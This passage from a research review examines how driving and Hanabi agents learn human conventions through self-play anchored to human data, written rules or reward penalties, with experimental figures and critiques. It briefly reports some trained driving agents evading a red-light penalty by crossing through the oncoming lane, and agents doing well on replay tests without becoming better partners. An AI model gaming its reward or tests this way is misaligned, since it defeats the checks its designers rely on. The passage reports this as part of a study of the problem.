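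Thirty minutes of data reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of SMART trained on 52 days of data. Increasing the data to 30 hours did not clearly change the at-fault rate further, though total collisions kept falling.

The spiced agents' remaining collisions were also less violent. The researchers estimated how much each impact changed the agent's velocity. They note that the risk of serious injury rises substantially when the change exceeds 15 miles per hour. About 50 of the 213 at-fault collisions by plain self-play agents exceeded this threshold, compared with about one of the 62 by spiced agents.

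But the spiced agents left the road more than twice as often as plain self-play agents. With 30 minutes of data, this cancelled out the reduction in collisions, so almost exactly the same share of journeys ended safely as without any data. Leaving the road is still a failure, though it may be less dangerous than hitting another car. Part of the increase may come from the simulator. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' movements through it, it counted 0.8% of journeys as leaving the road, or 1.2% after rounding the movements to the steps available to the agent. An agent that drives more like a person would probably be wrongly counted as leaving the road in the same way.

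Ten minutes of driving data was too little. Compared with using no data, it reduced at-fault collisions by a third, but total collisions rose and fewer journeys ended safely. The clone trained on 10 minutes was much poorer than the one trained on 30, coming close to the recorded movement 72% of the time in a test, compared with 87%.

Driving by itself among replayed traffic, the better clone arrived safely in only 37% of scenes, while the agent anchored to it did so in 97%. Self-play supplied most of the skill, as it did in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, where the agent needed only 20 observations. The 30 minutes of driving contain about 18,000 recorded movements, but consecutive movements are a tenth of a second apart and provide much the same information.

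SMART's low rate of safe arrivals exaggerates the difference in safety. After training on 52 days of data, SMART collided or left the road on at most 5.5% of journeys, so most of its failures were journeys it did not finish. Spiced self-play's lead in at-fault collisions also nearly disappears in harder traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 test scenes in which the recording vehicle's path crossed the most others. There, the spiced self-play agent with 30 minutes of data caused a collision in 2.6% of runs and SMART in 2.7%. They write that spiced self-play kept its advantage in these scenes, but the figures show a clear advantage only in safe arrivals, at 93% against 43%.

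### What the maps already contain

The 30 minutes include only the driving that the clone copied. Self-play also used up to 50,000 scenes from about 125 hours of recordings. Each scene supplied a road layout and, for each road user, a starting position and a goal, which was that road user's last recorded position. The agents never saw how people got from start to finish, but the endpoints alone are informative. If cars start in the right-hand lane and have to finish in the right-hand lane further on, an agent has little reason to drive on the left.

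Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the training with fewer scenes to see how much the scenes contribute. The table gives at-fault collision rates in the 200 hardest test scenes. The reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps each car in its lane at a safe distance from the one ahead.

| Scenes in self-play | Among replays, no driving data | Among replays, 30 minutes | Among reactive cars, no driving data | Among reactive cars, 30 minutes |
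|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 42.8% | 33.1% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 28.9% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 2.8% |

Increasing the number of training scenes from 10 to 10,000 reduced collisions with replayed cars from 46.2% to 4.1% without any human driving data. Adding 30 minutes of driving data reduced them further to 2.4%, so the variety of scenes made a much larger difference than the data. Practising in more scenes evidently helps agents drive with strangers, although Distelzweig and colleagues found that extra practice did not.

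*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* also shows how much agents can learn from a map. Researchers trained a clone in Boston, where people drive on the right, and used it as the anchor for self-play on maps of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The maps included the direction of traffic. A simple program placed cars on the lanes and gave them destinations, so the agents saw no driving from Singapore.

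The Boston clone reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenes. After self-play, the agents did so in 87% to 94%, depending on when training stopped. A clone trained on 3,200 Singapore scenes reached its goal in only 55%. In one Boston scene, a Singapore clone drifted left and hit an oncoming car head-on. After self-play on Boston maps, all the cars in the same scene kept right and arrived safely.

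In these experiments, the agents learned which side of the road to drive on from the map, even though the anchor had learned the opposite side. Adding recordings of Singapore drivers improved the results only modestly. But in the main tests every car ran the same policy, so the agents never had to fit in with local drivers. The researchers acknowledge that a map's structure alone does not capture local driving culture well. For example, a map won't show that drivers at a certain junction let one car in at a time.

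### Convention or general caution

In videos from Cornelisse and colleagues, agents trained with an anchor to human driving data leave larger gaps, cut in less and give way at junctions. The anchor may have taught them how people expect others to drive, or it may only have slowed them down, since a timid driver with no knowledge of local habits would behave the same way.

Other measurements do not settle the question. The researchers compared each agent's position with that of the recorded driver at the same moment. The average error along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6, and the sideways error fell from 2.4 metres to 1.3. The agents' pace therefore became much more human, and so did their paths. Slowing down alone does not obviously explain the change in paths, but the researchers note that much of the sideways error came from plain self-play agents swerving around replayed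 cars. Slower agents would have less need to swerve, so their lower speed may explain part of this improvement too.

The Singapore experiment suggests that an anchor can help without teaching local conventions. On the Singapore maps, agents anchored to the Boston clone drove more realistically than agents trained by self-play alone, especially in speed and acceleration. The clone had no data from Singapore drivers, so the improvement must have come from habits that drivers in both cities share.

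Driving more cautiously does not always reduce collisions, however. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one policy that could drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, and tested each style among rule-based cars. The policy collided slightly more often when driving cautiously than when driving normally, perhaps because hesitating in dense traffic creates dangerous situations. So slower driving may not explain all of the anchor's benefit.

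The replay test can make an agent look more or less dangerous than it is. Collisions that were not the agent's fault, such as being hit from behind, occurred in 0.6% of journeys for plain self-play, 2.5% with 10 minutes of data and 1.3% with 30 minutes (all collisions minus at-fault ones). If replayed cars are hitting slow agents, real drivers would prevent many of these collisions by braking. But an agent that cuts in too closely and gets hit from behind would also not count as at fault, and cutting in like this is one of the main dangers of learning to drive among copies of oneself.

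An agent can also learn to do well in replay tests without becoming a better partner. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents entirely among replayed cars. These agents caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of replay tests, fewer than any spiced agent, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of tests when every car used their policy. Unlike human drivers, replayed cars never brake for the agent, so it can learn to stay out of their way.

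The reactive cars in the earlier table remove this problem, and the data helped less with them. With 50,000 scenes, 30 minutes of driving data lowered at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%, compared with 4.9% to 2.6% among replays. With 10,000 scenes, the data gave no benefit. Part of the improvement among replays might have come from avoiding cars that cannot react. The agents might also have learned human habits that are useless with cars driven by a formula.

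A useful experiment would slow down the plain self-play agents without showing them any human driving. Researchers could discount future rewards less, or add a small penalty for speed, until these agents also took about 64 steps per journey. If their at-fault collisions then fell from 2.1% to about 0.7%, slower driving would be enough to explain the result. If the rate stayed well above that, the agents trained with human data must have learned something more from it.

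The two-group comparison that would separate convention from skill in Diplomacy would also directly test whether agents had learned driving conventions. It would need recordings from two places where people drive at similar speeds but give way differently, and self-play for both groups would have to use the same maps. If the agents had learned local conventions, each would cause fewer collisions when driving with people from the place it was trained on than with people from the other place.

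The Waymo recordings are not well suited to this. Cornelisse and colleagues report that an expert drove the recording vehicle by hand, so the anchor learned from one company's professional drivers, who may leave more room than most people do. They also raise the possibility that so little data was enough because Waymo's recordings are so alike. To check, they trained SMART on equally small samples, and it did badly. But SMART had to learn how to drive from those samples as well as people's habits, so its poor result does not show how varied the habits were. Learning the habits of a city with many driving styles might take much more than 30 minutes of recordings.

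Cornelisse and colleagues do not settle whether good results with replays and rule-based cars carry over to real roads. A safer intermediate test would be to have people drive the other cars in the simulator, where they could brake for the agent, wait for it to go first, or refuse to let it in.

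## Hanabi, where a small sample of human games falls short

Hanabi is more demanding than the driving tests, where replayed cars don't react to the agent, so nobody has to interpret its behaviour. In Hanabi, each player acts on the other's hints, and a few misread hints can lose the game.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees only their partner's. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. Giving a hint uses a token, and discarding a card or playing a 5 restores one. The team loses a life when it plays a card that doesn't fit. In the tests described here, a team that loses all three lives scores zero. In the Other-Play test with board game club members, teams that lost all their lives kept their points, so those scores are not comparable with these.

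### What one hint can mean

Many players on hanab.live follow the H-Group conventions, which their community publishes and teaches. New cards enter a player's hand on the left, and players normally discard the rightmost card that no hint has touched.

Suppose the red 1 is on the table, Ann holds no red cards, and nobody has yet discarded or given a hint. Ann tells Bob that his leftmost and middle cards are red. Nine red cards are hidden from Bob, and only two of them, the red 2s, are playable. If he takes the hint literally, his leftmost card has a 2/9 (22%) chance of being playable, so playing it would be reckless.

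Under the conventions, a hint that touches several new cards is about only one of them. If the hint misses the card Bob would discard next, it is about the leftmost new card and means he should play it. So Bob can conclude that his leftmost card is a red 2. If the hint had also touched his rightmost card, the one he would discard next, it would have been about that card instead.

An observer who sees Bob play his leftmost card cannot tell which rule he followed, because "play the newest card", "play the leftmost card the hint touched" and the actual convention would all produce that move. Lewis described this ambiguity of precedents, and an agent needs to see games with different arrangements of cards to resolve it.

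In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) stress that the H-Group conventions are a collection of techniques rather than a single strategy. Players learn more of them as they improve, and combine them differently within a game. A sample of games therefore includes players who know different parts of the system.

### Learning from 240,000 games

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, had no shortage of data. They obtained about 240,000 two-player games from another site, BoardGameArena, and trained a clone that averaged 19.72 points with a copy of itself. They doubted that observationally augmented self-play could model such a large mixture of players with different levels of skill. Their own method has three steps:

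1. A search anchored to the clone plays 250,000 new games. By varying the strength of the anchor, the researchers simulated players ranging from average to exceptional, then trained one model to imitate them all.
2. The agent trains as a best response to this model, with a small penalty for moves that the clone considers unlikely.
3. During a real game, the agent also searches before each move to avoid blunders in situations that its training did not cover.

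The first step alone occupied 500 graphics processors for 42 hours.

In the first test with people, 56 volunteers each played with a human expert, with this agent, and with an ordinary best response to the clone. Volunteers rated their own skill and did not know who their partner was. The table gives average scores. It does not show the two newcomers as a separate group, but the overall average includes them.

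| Partner | All 56 | 17 beginners | 23 intermediate players | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.54 | 9.12 | 14.57 | 23.14 |
| Ordinary best response | 16.73 | 14.82 | 19.48 | 16.93 |
| Three-step agent | 17.18 | 14.47 | 18.52 | 19.29 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that their agent outperformed the human experts, but the evidence is weak. The agent's lead of 2.6 points is less than 1.5 standard errors, assuming the scores are independent.

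Human experts scored 3.9 points higher than the three-step agent when paired with other experts, but 5.4 points lower when paired with beginners. If the experts differed from the agent only in being more skilled, they should not have done worse with beginners. The researchers suggest that experts recognise a few well-known sets of conventions in one another's play, and that few experts play on BoardGameArena, where the agent's data came from. The difference between the two gaps, 9.2 points, is about twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence that conventions matter here, though the groups were small.

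In a second test, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with the three-step agent and got perfect scores in 32% of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the ordinary best response. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.097 for average points and p = 0.058 for perfect scores). The researchers say the method's main limitation is that it needs large amounts of human data.

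### A challenge with 1,858 games

Dizdarević and colleagues set up a challenge to encourage methods that need less data. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, but released only 1,858 and 1,221 of them, respectively. For their own baselines, they trained agents on 1,000 of the released games in each setting and used the rest to choose between training runs.

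Entrants are scored on how well their agents play with human proxies. The researchers built these in two steps:

1. They trained clones on the large collection. Each clone's network keeps a memory of the game so far, so it can respond to what its partner has done.
2. They continued training each clone by self-play, with a KL penalty that kept it close to its original behaviour.

Self-play training raised the two-player clones' scores when paired with copies of themselves by 3 to 4 points, to 22.55 and 22.97. It also cut the share of games in which they lost all their lives from 11% and 18% to at most 0.1% in the finished proxies. The researchers run the proxies on their own server, so entrants cannot train against them.

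These are the average scores with the proxies that the researchers published in 2025:

| Agent | Human games | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | small sample | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Anchored self-play | small sample | 12.76 | 14.03 |
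| Plain self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone alone | small sample | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Proxies with copies of themselves | full collection | 22.76 | 20.86 |

In the two-player game, off-belief learning beat every method that used the small sample, although it used no human data. The sample still helped somewhat, since a best response to the clone scored almost twice as much as plain self-play, even though the clone itself was a very poor partner. Anchored self-play, the closest relative of the method that worked for driving, scored only 2.6 points more than plain self-play. Even that gain is uncertain, because the two agents used different kinds of network and the researchers trained plain self-play only once.

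Agents that predicted people's moves well did not necessarily cooperate well. In unseen two-player games, the small-sample clone predicted 46% of moves and the best response to it predicted 25%, but the best response scored 17 points more with the proxies.

With three players, anchored self-play instead beat the best response to a clone. One likely reason is that even the three-player clones trained on the full collection lost all their lives in 66% to 76% of games with copies of themselves. An agent whose training partners usually lose has little chance to learn from their better habits. Anchored self-play also starts from the clone, but its training partners are copies of the agent itself, which improve as it does. The researchers had no trained three-player version of off-belief learning, so its advantage might not carry over to three players.

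### Describing the conventions to a language model

Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, without any training on Hanabi. Each turn, they gave it the rules and the state of the game in words. In one version, they also described the basic H-Group conventions, including how to tell which card a hint is about and which card to discard.

With two players, the description raised the average score from 5.43 to 9.91. With three, the average was almost the same without the description (14.38) as with it (14.62), and both scores were higher than those of the other three-player baselines. The model played only 100 games, while the other agents played 1,000. If each version played 100, the two-player gain is at least 2.8 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

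Even with the description, the two-player version lost all its lives in at least half of its games. The instructions may have contributed, because the prompt printed in the paper gives the team three hint tokens and eight lives instead of the reverse, though the example game state that follows has the correct number of lives. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model could apply the conventions with accurate instructions.

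### Measuring the conventions in the games

A low score shows that an agent and its partner failed to coordinate, but not which conventions the agent lacked. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compare each play with what the player could have worked out from the hints' literal content. Their program considers every arrangement of the hidden cards that fits the hints and the visible cards, and calculates the probability p̂ that the played card will fail. Let y be 1 if the card does fail and 0 if it doesn't. Over N plays, the convention gap is

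(p̂₁ + … + p̂_N)/N − (y₁ + … + y_N)/N

For Bob's leftmost card, p̂ is 7/9, or 78%. If Bob made many such plays and only 5% failed, the gap between p̂ and the observed failure rate would be 73 percentage points.

The gap provably approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what has happened openly in the game, and the partner's choice of action reveals nothing beyond its literal content. Every arrangement that fits the record is then equally likely, so p̂ is the true probability of failure.

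A positive gap does not prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces one. But the partner's choice of hints clearly affects the gap. In an older collection of games between people and three programs, the cards people played had a similar literal chance of failing with each program, between 38% and 41%. With a program that chose hints without accounting for how the person would respond, 34.4% of people's plays failed, a gap of 6.2 points. With one that chose hints to prompt a particular action, 14.4% failed, a gap of 24.1 points.

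The figures mentioned earlier, 26.16 points for people and 1.57 to 21.68 for off-belief agents, are convention gaps. Fukushima and Puphal found that three quarters of the fifth-level agents' gap comes from their habit of playing a card as soon as the partner has hinted its colour. In this situation, people's gap is about the same as the agents', at 40.9 points against 40.3.

The largest difference is in indirect reference, where a hint about one card tells someone to play another. The best-known example is the finesse. Suppose that in a three-player game the red 1 is on the table and Ann hints at Carol's red 3, which isn't playable yet. Bob, whose turn comes before Carol's, concludes that Ann is counting on him to play the red 2. By convention, he assumes it is his leftmost unhinted card and plays that card. Carol can then play her 3, so one hint leads to two plays.

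In the two-player recordings, people played an unhinted card right after a colour hint about another card 193 times. Based only on the literal meaning of the hints, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. Fifth-level agents rarely make such plays.

### What cloned players keep

The games released for the challenge show almost the same pattern of gaps as the other recordings from hanab.live, so the small sample contains these conventions. Fukushima and Puphal tested whether a clone could learn them by training one on 1,700 of the released games. As a control, they trained a second clone on a similar number of games played by fifth-level agents.

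The human clone lost every game it played with a copy of itself, so the researchers paired it with a fifth-level agent for 500 games. When the partner had just hinted the colour of the clone's newest card, the clone's gap was 59.9 points, slightly above the fifth-level agents' 56.8. After a colour hint to a different card, the gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. When no hint had touched the newest card, the gap was −32.0 points, and 95.5% of plays of that card failed. The clone had learned that people sometimes play such cards, but it played them at the wrong times.

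A plausible cause is that indirect reference after a colour hint is rare. It accounts for about 1% of plays in the released games, or roughly 430 examples in 1,700 games, spread over many different positions. The control clone kept most of its source's pattern, so cloning can work at this scale when the important situations are common. Increasing the number of games from 1,858 to 20,000 raised the correlation between a control clone's gaps and its source's gaps from 0.842 to 0.967.

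However, the choice of partner puts the human clone at a disadvantage. Fifth-level agents seldom use the finesse, so their hints do not mean what the same hints would mean from a person. Some of the clone's failures may therefore have been correct responses to a human convention that its partner was not using. The control clone did not face this problem because its partner shared its conventions. A fairer test would pair the human clone with people.

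### Proxies made by the same method

The challenge has a circularity problem because the researchers made the proxies with one of the methods they tested, which clones people's play and then anchors self-play to the clone. An agent could score well by sharing side effects of this method that are absent from human play. The best response trained on the full collection has a similar advantage, because its training partner learned from the same games as the proxies.

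Dizdarević and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the proxies still play like people:

- The two-player proxies correctly predicted 63% of people's moves in unseen games, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones they started from.
- They gave hints about as often as people did, and knew about as much from hints about the cards they played.
- They cooperated well with the original clones. An agent that trained from the same starting point without the penalty did not.
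- In a game that the researchers reviewed move by move, a proxy pair followed the H-Group conventions in 88% of moves.

The prediction test is the strongest reply to the charge of circularity because it uses real human moves. But it averages over all moves, so a proxy could miss nearly every finesse and lose very little accuracy. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the proxies, which learned from far more games than Fukushima and Puphal's own clones and received further training. It is therefore unknown whether the proxies can interpret indirect reference. The researchers who built the proxies say the ultimate test would be games with people.

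The shared method should have favoured anchored self-play, which makes its poor two-player score more convincing. Off-belief learning's high score is less certain, because if the proxies have lost the rarer human conventions, an agent that never learned them will do better with the proxies than with people. Hu and colleagues report that earlier agents trained without human data scored around 16 with a clone similar to their BoardGameArena clone, while best responses trained on human data scored around 23.

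### Why driving needed less data

Thirty minutes of recorded driving reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds, but with 1,000 Hanabi games, anchored self-play still fell 10 points short of the proxies. The number of recorded actions does not explain the difference, because the Hanabi sample was larger, with about 65,000 moves compared with about 18,000 movements in the driving sample.

The challenge tested whether more data would help in Hanabi. With the full collection, the score of a best response to a clone rose from 19.41 to 22.59 points with two players and from 11.89 to 18.80 with three. These gains confirm that 1,000 games were too few for the method. In driving, the at-fault collision rate did not clearly improve beyond 30 minutes of data, but the results do not explain why Hanabi needs more.

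A small sample of human games may fall short because important situations are rare in it, an explanation that has been partly tested. The clones lost conventions that seldom appeared in their data, though their unfamiliar partner may have contributed. A direct test would keep the number of games fixed but include more games with finesses. If rarity is the cause, agents trained on this sample should learn the finesse much better.

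Another possible reason is that an agent has less to learn from the data in driving than in Hanabi. Plain self-play agents already arrived safely in 96.7% of replay tests, because the maps, destinations and penalties for crashing determine most of what a driver should do. A Hanabi hint uses one token whatever it means, so the rewards allow many different conventions, and plain self-play scored only 10.16 out of 25 with the proxies. These figures fit this explanation, but the studies did not test it. Researchers could test it by giving Hanabi teams more hint tokens, which would reduce the need for conventions, and checking whether a small sample then helped more.

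The driving data came from expert drivers at one company, whereas the Hanabi players used different parts of a large system of conventions. Neither study tested whether this variety matters. Researchers could find out by comparing 1,000 games by players who know the same techniques with 1,000 by a mixed group.

Some of the contrast may come from the tests themselves. A replayed car does not have to interpret the agent's actions, but a Hanabi proxy acts on the agent's hints, so either can misread the other. The scoring is also harsh. Other-Play's median two-player score was 19, five points above its average, which suggests that a minority of disastrous games pulled the average down. Nobody has rescored the challenge to see how much this affects the comparison between methods.

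The baselines also do not settle whether a better method could use the small sample. None of them used observationally augmented self-play or combined human games with off-belief learning. An agent starting from off-belief learning's 21.04 points would need only 1.7 more to match the proxies' own score, and could use the 1,000 games to learn the conventions it lacked.

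## Learned conventions compared with written rules

The H-Group community has already written down many of the conventions that Hanabi agents struggle to learn from the group's games. A designer who knows a group's convention can forbid the agent to break it, or reduce the agent's reward when it does, instead of leaving the agent to infer the convention from behaviour.

### Forbidding the alternatives

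In *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995), Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied rules that a designer gives to a whole group of robots in advance. Their social laws forbid certain actions in certain states. A law is useful if each robot can still reach its goals whatever lawful actions the others take.

One of their laws prevents collisions between robots on a square grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, every robot must move one square per time step around a single circuit. From the top right corner, the circuit runs left along the first row, drops down a row, and runs right along the second row as far as the ninth column. It continues down the grid in this way until the tenth row, where it runs right to the last column and then up that column to the top.

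Robots that start on different squares can never collide, because they all advance together and stay the same distance apart on the circuit. They don't need to see each other or communicate. However, a journey around the circuit averages 50 steps and can take 99, while a direct route between two squares averages 6.7 and takes at most 18. Shoham and Tennenholtz also designed faster laws for grids with fewer robots. They proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large problem.

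The circuit would work equally well in the opposite direction, so the designer is choosing a convention for the group. A visiting robot that went the other way would soon meet another head-on. Social laws therefore suit a warehouse where one company controls every robot. The designer of a single robot on a public street cannot impose a law on the others, and so has to find out which one they follow.

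### Penalising the wrong side

In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Chen, Everett and colleagues wrote a convention into the reward instead. They wanted a robot to move among pedestrians at walking speed. Agents trained only to reach their destinations quickly without colliding had already developed conventions, but not ones that people would recognise. Two identical agents passed each other on the right, while two agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. These conventions depended on how the network was initialised and on the random situations encountered in training.

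The researchers found it hard to specify exactly how people pass each other, but easy to specify what breaks the norm. They added a penalty for being in any of three kinds of situation:

- **Passing on the wrong side.** An oncoming agent is 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the right.
- **Overtaking on the wrong side.** A slower agent moving in roughly the same direction is up to 3 metres ahead and up to 1 metre to the left.
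- **Crossing on the wrong side.** An agent whose path crosses the robot's is within 2 metres, and the two are passing the wrong way round.

With these penalties, the agents learned to pass on the right in every test case within 700 training episodes. Shrinking the zones by 30% delayed learning to about 1,250 episodes but had little effect on the final behaviour. Zones that were too large could make training unstable. Agents trained with mirror-image zones passed on the left.

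The two-driver game suggests why a small penalty can be enough. Suppose each driver loses f for keeping left. Keeping left is the better choice only if the other driver does so with a probability above (1 + f)/2. With f = 0.2, this threshold is 0.6, so drivers who start evenly split will move to the right, while drivers who already keep left 70% of the time will stay on the left. A small penalty therefore works best before the agents have settled on a side.

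Later designers have used other penalties. *SRL-ORCA* (2023) gives each agent a penalty area that is 1.5 times as wide on its right as on its left, which leads agents to pass on the right. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) reports that every study it covers rewards arrival and penalises collisions and uncomfortable closeness. Some also penalise moving against the flow of pedestrians or cutting through a space where people are interacting. Designers have to notice each of these norms before they can write a penalty for it.

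### Nine reward terms without human data

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained driving agents by self-play, without any human driving data, in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The agents covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. They then outperformed programs specialised for each of three standard driving tests. When every car used the trained policy with settings that favoured safety, each averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

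The reward had nine terms. Agents gained reward for reaching waypoints, keeping to their lane and making progress. They lost it for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a line at a red light. They also lost reward as time passed, except while stationary.

The lane term also rewarded driving in the direction marked on the map, so the agents did not have to agree on a side of the road. The researchers mirrored some maps at random, which turned right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic.

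Several other design choices affected how the agents drove. Red lights lasted at most ten seconds, because agents that discount future rewards might otherwise run them. Up to 5% of the simulated drivers sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked for no reason, so the rest learned to drive defensively. Each agent had its own randomly chosen reward weights, which produced both cautious and aggressive drivers.

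Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues cite its nine tuned terms as an example of laborious reward engineering. Each description is partly right. The agents learned to take turns when two lanes became one, although no term specifies how to merge. But the designers wrote the direction of traffic and the meaning of a red light into the reward, and they had to choose the range for each random weight.

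Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar reward on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. The map marks the lines where drivers on side roads must give way, but the reward had no penalty for ignoring them. The researchers staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one approaching from a side road with such a line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When they hid the lines, only one of the 63 outcomes changed.

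These agents had evidently found a way to decide who goes first that works among copies of themselves but almost ignores the markings. A person on the main road would expect the other car to wait. Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same problem with sides of the road, in agents with a much less detailed reward.

Some agents also avoided the red-light penalty. It applied to crossing a line that covered only the incoming lane, so they drove around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the others arose because the test defined a violation differently from the simulator. GIGAFLOW's agents committed very few violations with what appears to be a similar penalty, so such a penalty does not always lead to this behaviour. Sisask and colleagues used networks about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's.

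A better penalty could close the red-light gap, but giving way is harder to specify. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has given way, and they suggest using human driving data for such behaviour.

### Instructions in words

A designer can also describe a convention in ordinary language. Hengyuan Hu and Dorsa Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, start with a short instruction about how the agent should play. A language model reads it together with a description of the current situation, and gives a probability to each possible action. These probabilities then act as the anchor in self-play, replacing a model trained on recordings. In one version, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

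Q(s, a) + λ log p(a | s, instruction)

where Q is the expected future reward, p is the language model's probability and λ is the weight on the instruction.

In the two-driver game, the instruction "keep right" would therefore work the same way as an anchor trained on recordings of right-hand traffic. It would determine which equilibrium the drivers reach, and they would learn the skill through self-play.

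Hu and Sadigh used different instructions to produce Hanabi agents that relied mainly on colour hints or mainly on number hints. People coordinated significantly better with an agent when they knew its instruction. Written guidance also helped language models in two-player Hanabi and the cat-and-dog game, without further training.

An instruction is much easier to obtain than a set of recordings, but someone must know the convention and be able to put it into words. A Londoner can tell a visitor to keep left, but would struggle to say how large a gap in traffic is enough. The language model must also connect the words with the agent's actions, which is easier for "hint red" than for a steering angle of five degrees.

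### What the designer still decides

Learning from behaviour removes some of this work, but designers still make many choices. The table compares Chen and colleagues' robot and GIGAFLOW with spiced self-play, which anchors driving agents to a small amount of human data.

| | Chen and colleagues | GIGAFLOW | Spiced self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | A destination, reached quickly | A series of waypoints | The recorded road user's last position |
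| **Penalties** | Collisions and three kinds of norm violation | Collisions, leaving the road, red lights and others | Collisions and leaving the road |
| **Which side to use** | Penalty zones | Map and lane reward | Map, start and end points, recordings |
| **Who goes first** | Crossing penalty and self-play | Red-light penalty and self-play | Recordings and self-play |

When conventions are learned, the designer also builds the simulator, decides what the agent can see, and sets the strength of the anchor. Most importantly, the designer chooses whose behaviour to record. Recording Waymo's drivers rather than a city's taxi drivers can determine how much room an agent leaves, just as Chen and colleagues determined the passing side by where they put the penalty zone. The choice of drivers is easier to overlook because it isn't written in the program.

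Agents can coordinate without explicit rules only in the sense that nobody has to write the convention into the agents. Cornelisse and Vinitsky, for example, left road rules out of their reward so that agents would learn them from human data.

The people whose behaviour an agent observes have often learned from written rules. Drivers study traffic law to get a licence, and many players on hanab.live read the H-Group's guide. An agent that copies these people benefits from the rules without reading them. Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game is a purer example of coordination without rules, because no rule told its simulated drivers which side to settle on.

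### Conventions, habits and violations

Recordings of behaviour seldom show whether a rule required what people did. Suppose nine in ten local drivers roll through a stop sign when the road is clear. An anchor trained on them will give rolling a probability of 0.9. If the simulator's reward is the same for rolling and stopping, the agent will also roll 90% of the time.

A designer who recognises this as a violation could add a penalty d for rolling, but that would write the rule into the reward. With the KL penalty measured from agent to anchor, the odds of rolling fall from 9 to 9 exp(−d/λ). For λ = 0.1, d must exceed about 0.22 before the agent stops more often than it rolls.

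When the reward covers a mistake, the agent can often correct it without help. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the human actions they had inferred from recordings, vehicles left the road more than 12% of the time, partly because of noise in the data. Their trained agents did so 2% to 4% of the time in the scenes they had practised. The simulator removed cars that left the road before they could earn their reward, but it had no similar penalty for drivers who broke a traffic law without crashing.

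An agent could use Lewis's definition to separate conventions from mere habits. It could check in a simulator whether a driver who alone departs from a pattern does worse, and whether another pattern would work as well if everyone adopted it. Keeping right passes both tests, but rolling through an empty junction fails the first if a driver who stops when others don't is no worse off. Neither observationally augmented self-play nor anchored self-play includes this check, and it would not identify which patterns are illegal.

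Small samples also tend to miss rare situations. If a driver has to make way for an ambulance about once every 50 hours, 30 minutes of recordings has about a 1% chance of including an example. The agent may learn from self-play not to hit the ambulance, but not that local drivers pull over to the right and stop. A written rule can cover this in one sentence, but written rules also have gaps. Tucker and colleagues point out that conventions fixed in advance by a programmer will fail in situations the programmer did not foresee. An agent that has practised widely may at least find a safe response.

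A social law is also easy to inspect. Anyone can read the grid law and prove that robots that obey it will not collide. A trained driving network has no written rule to read, so researchers have to infer its rule from experiments. Sisask and colleagues hid the give-way lines and found that the lines hardly mattered, but this did not show what the cars used to decide who went first. When an agent is trained from a written instruction, researchers can read the rule but still have to check that the agent follows it.

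### Whether an agent should conform

The main argument for following local practice is that it makes an agent predictable. If everyone rolls through a stop sign, a driver may not expect the car in front to stop completely, and may hit it from behind. When two conventions are equally good, such as passing on the left or the right, an agent gains nothing by insisting on its own.

Local practice can also be unsafe or unfair. Suppose drivers in a town usually stop for people waiting at a crossing, but not for wheelchair users, who take longer to cross. An agent trained partly on these drivers' behaviour could learn to do the same. A reward for arriving safely would not correct this, because no collision occurs. A written requirement to stop for everyone would correct it, and the agent could still follow other local conventions, such as which side to drive on. The designer might also need to make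 the agent brake earlier, so that drivers behind have time to react.

Tucker and colleagues raise two further objections. First, a team whose members have different strengths may do better than a uniform one. Second, if every newcomer adopts the existing strategy early on, the team may never discover a better one. In the stag hunt, an agent that joins a group of foragers and learns to forage will do well individually but will not help the group start hunting.

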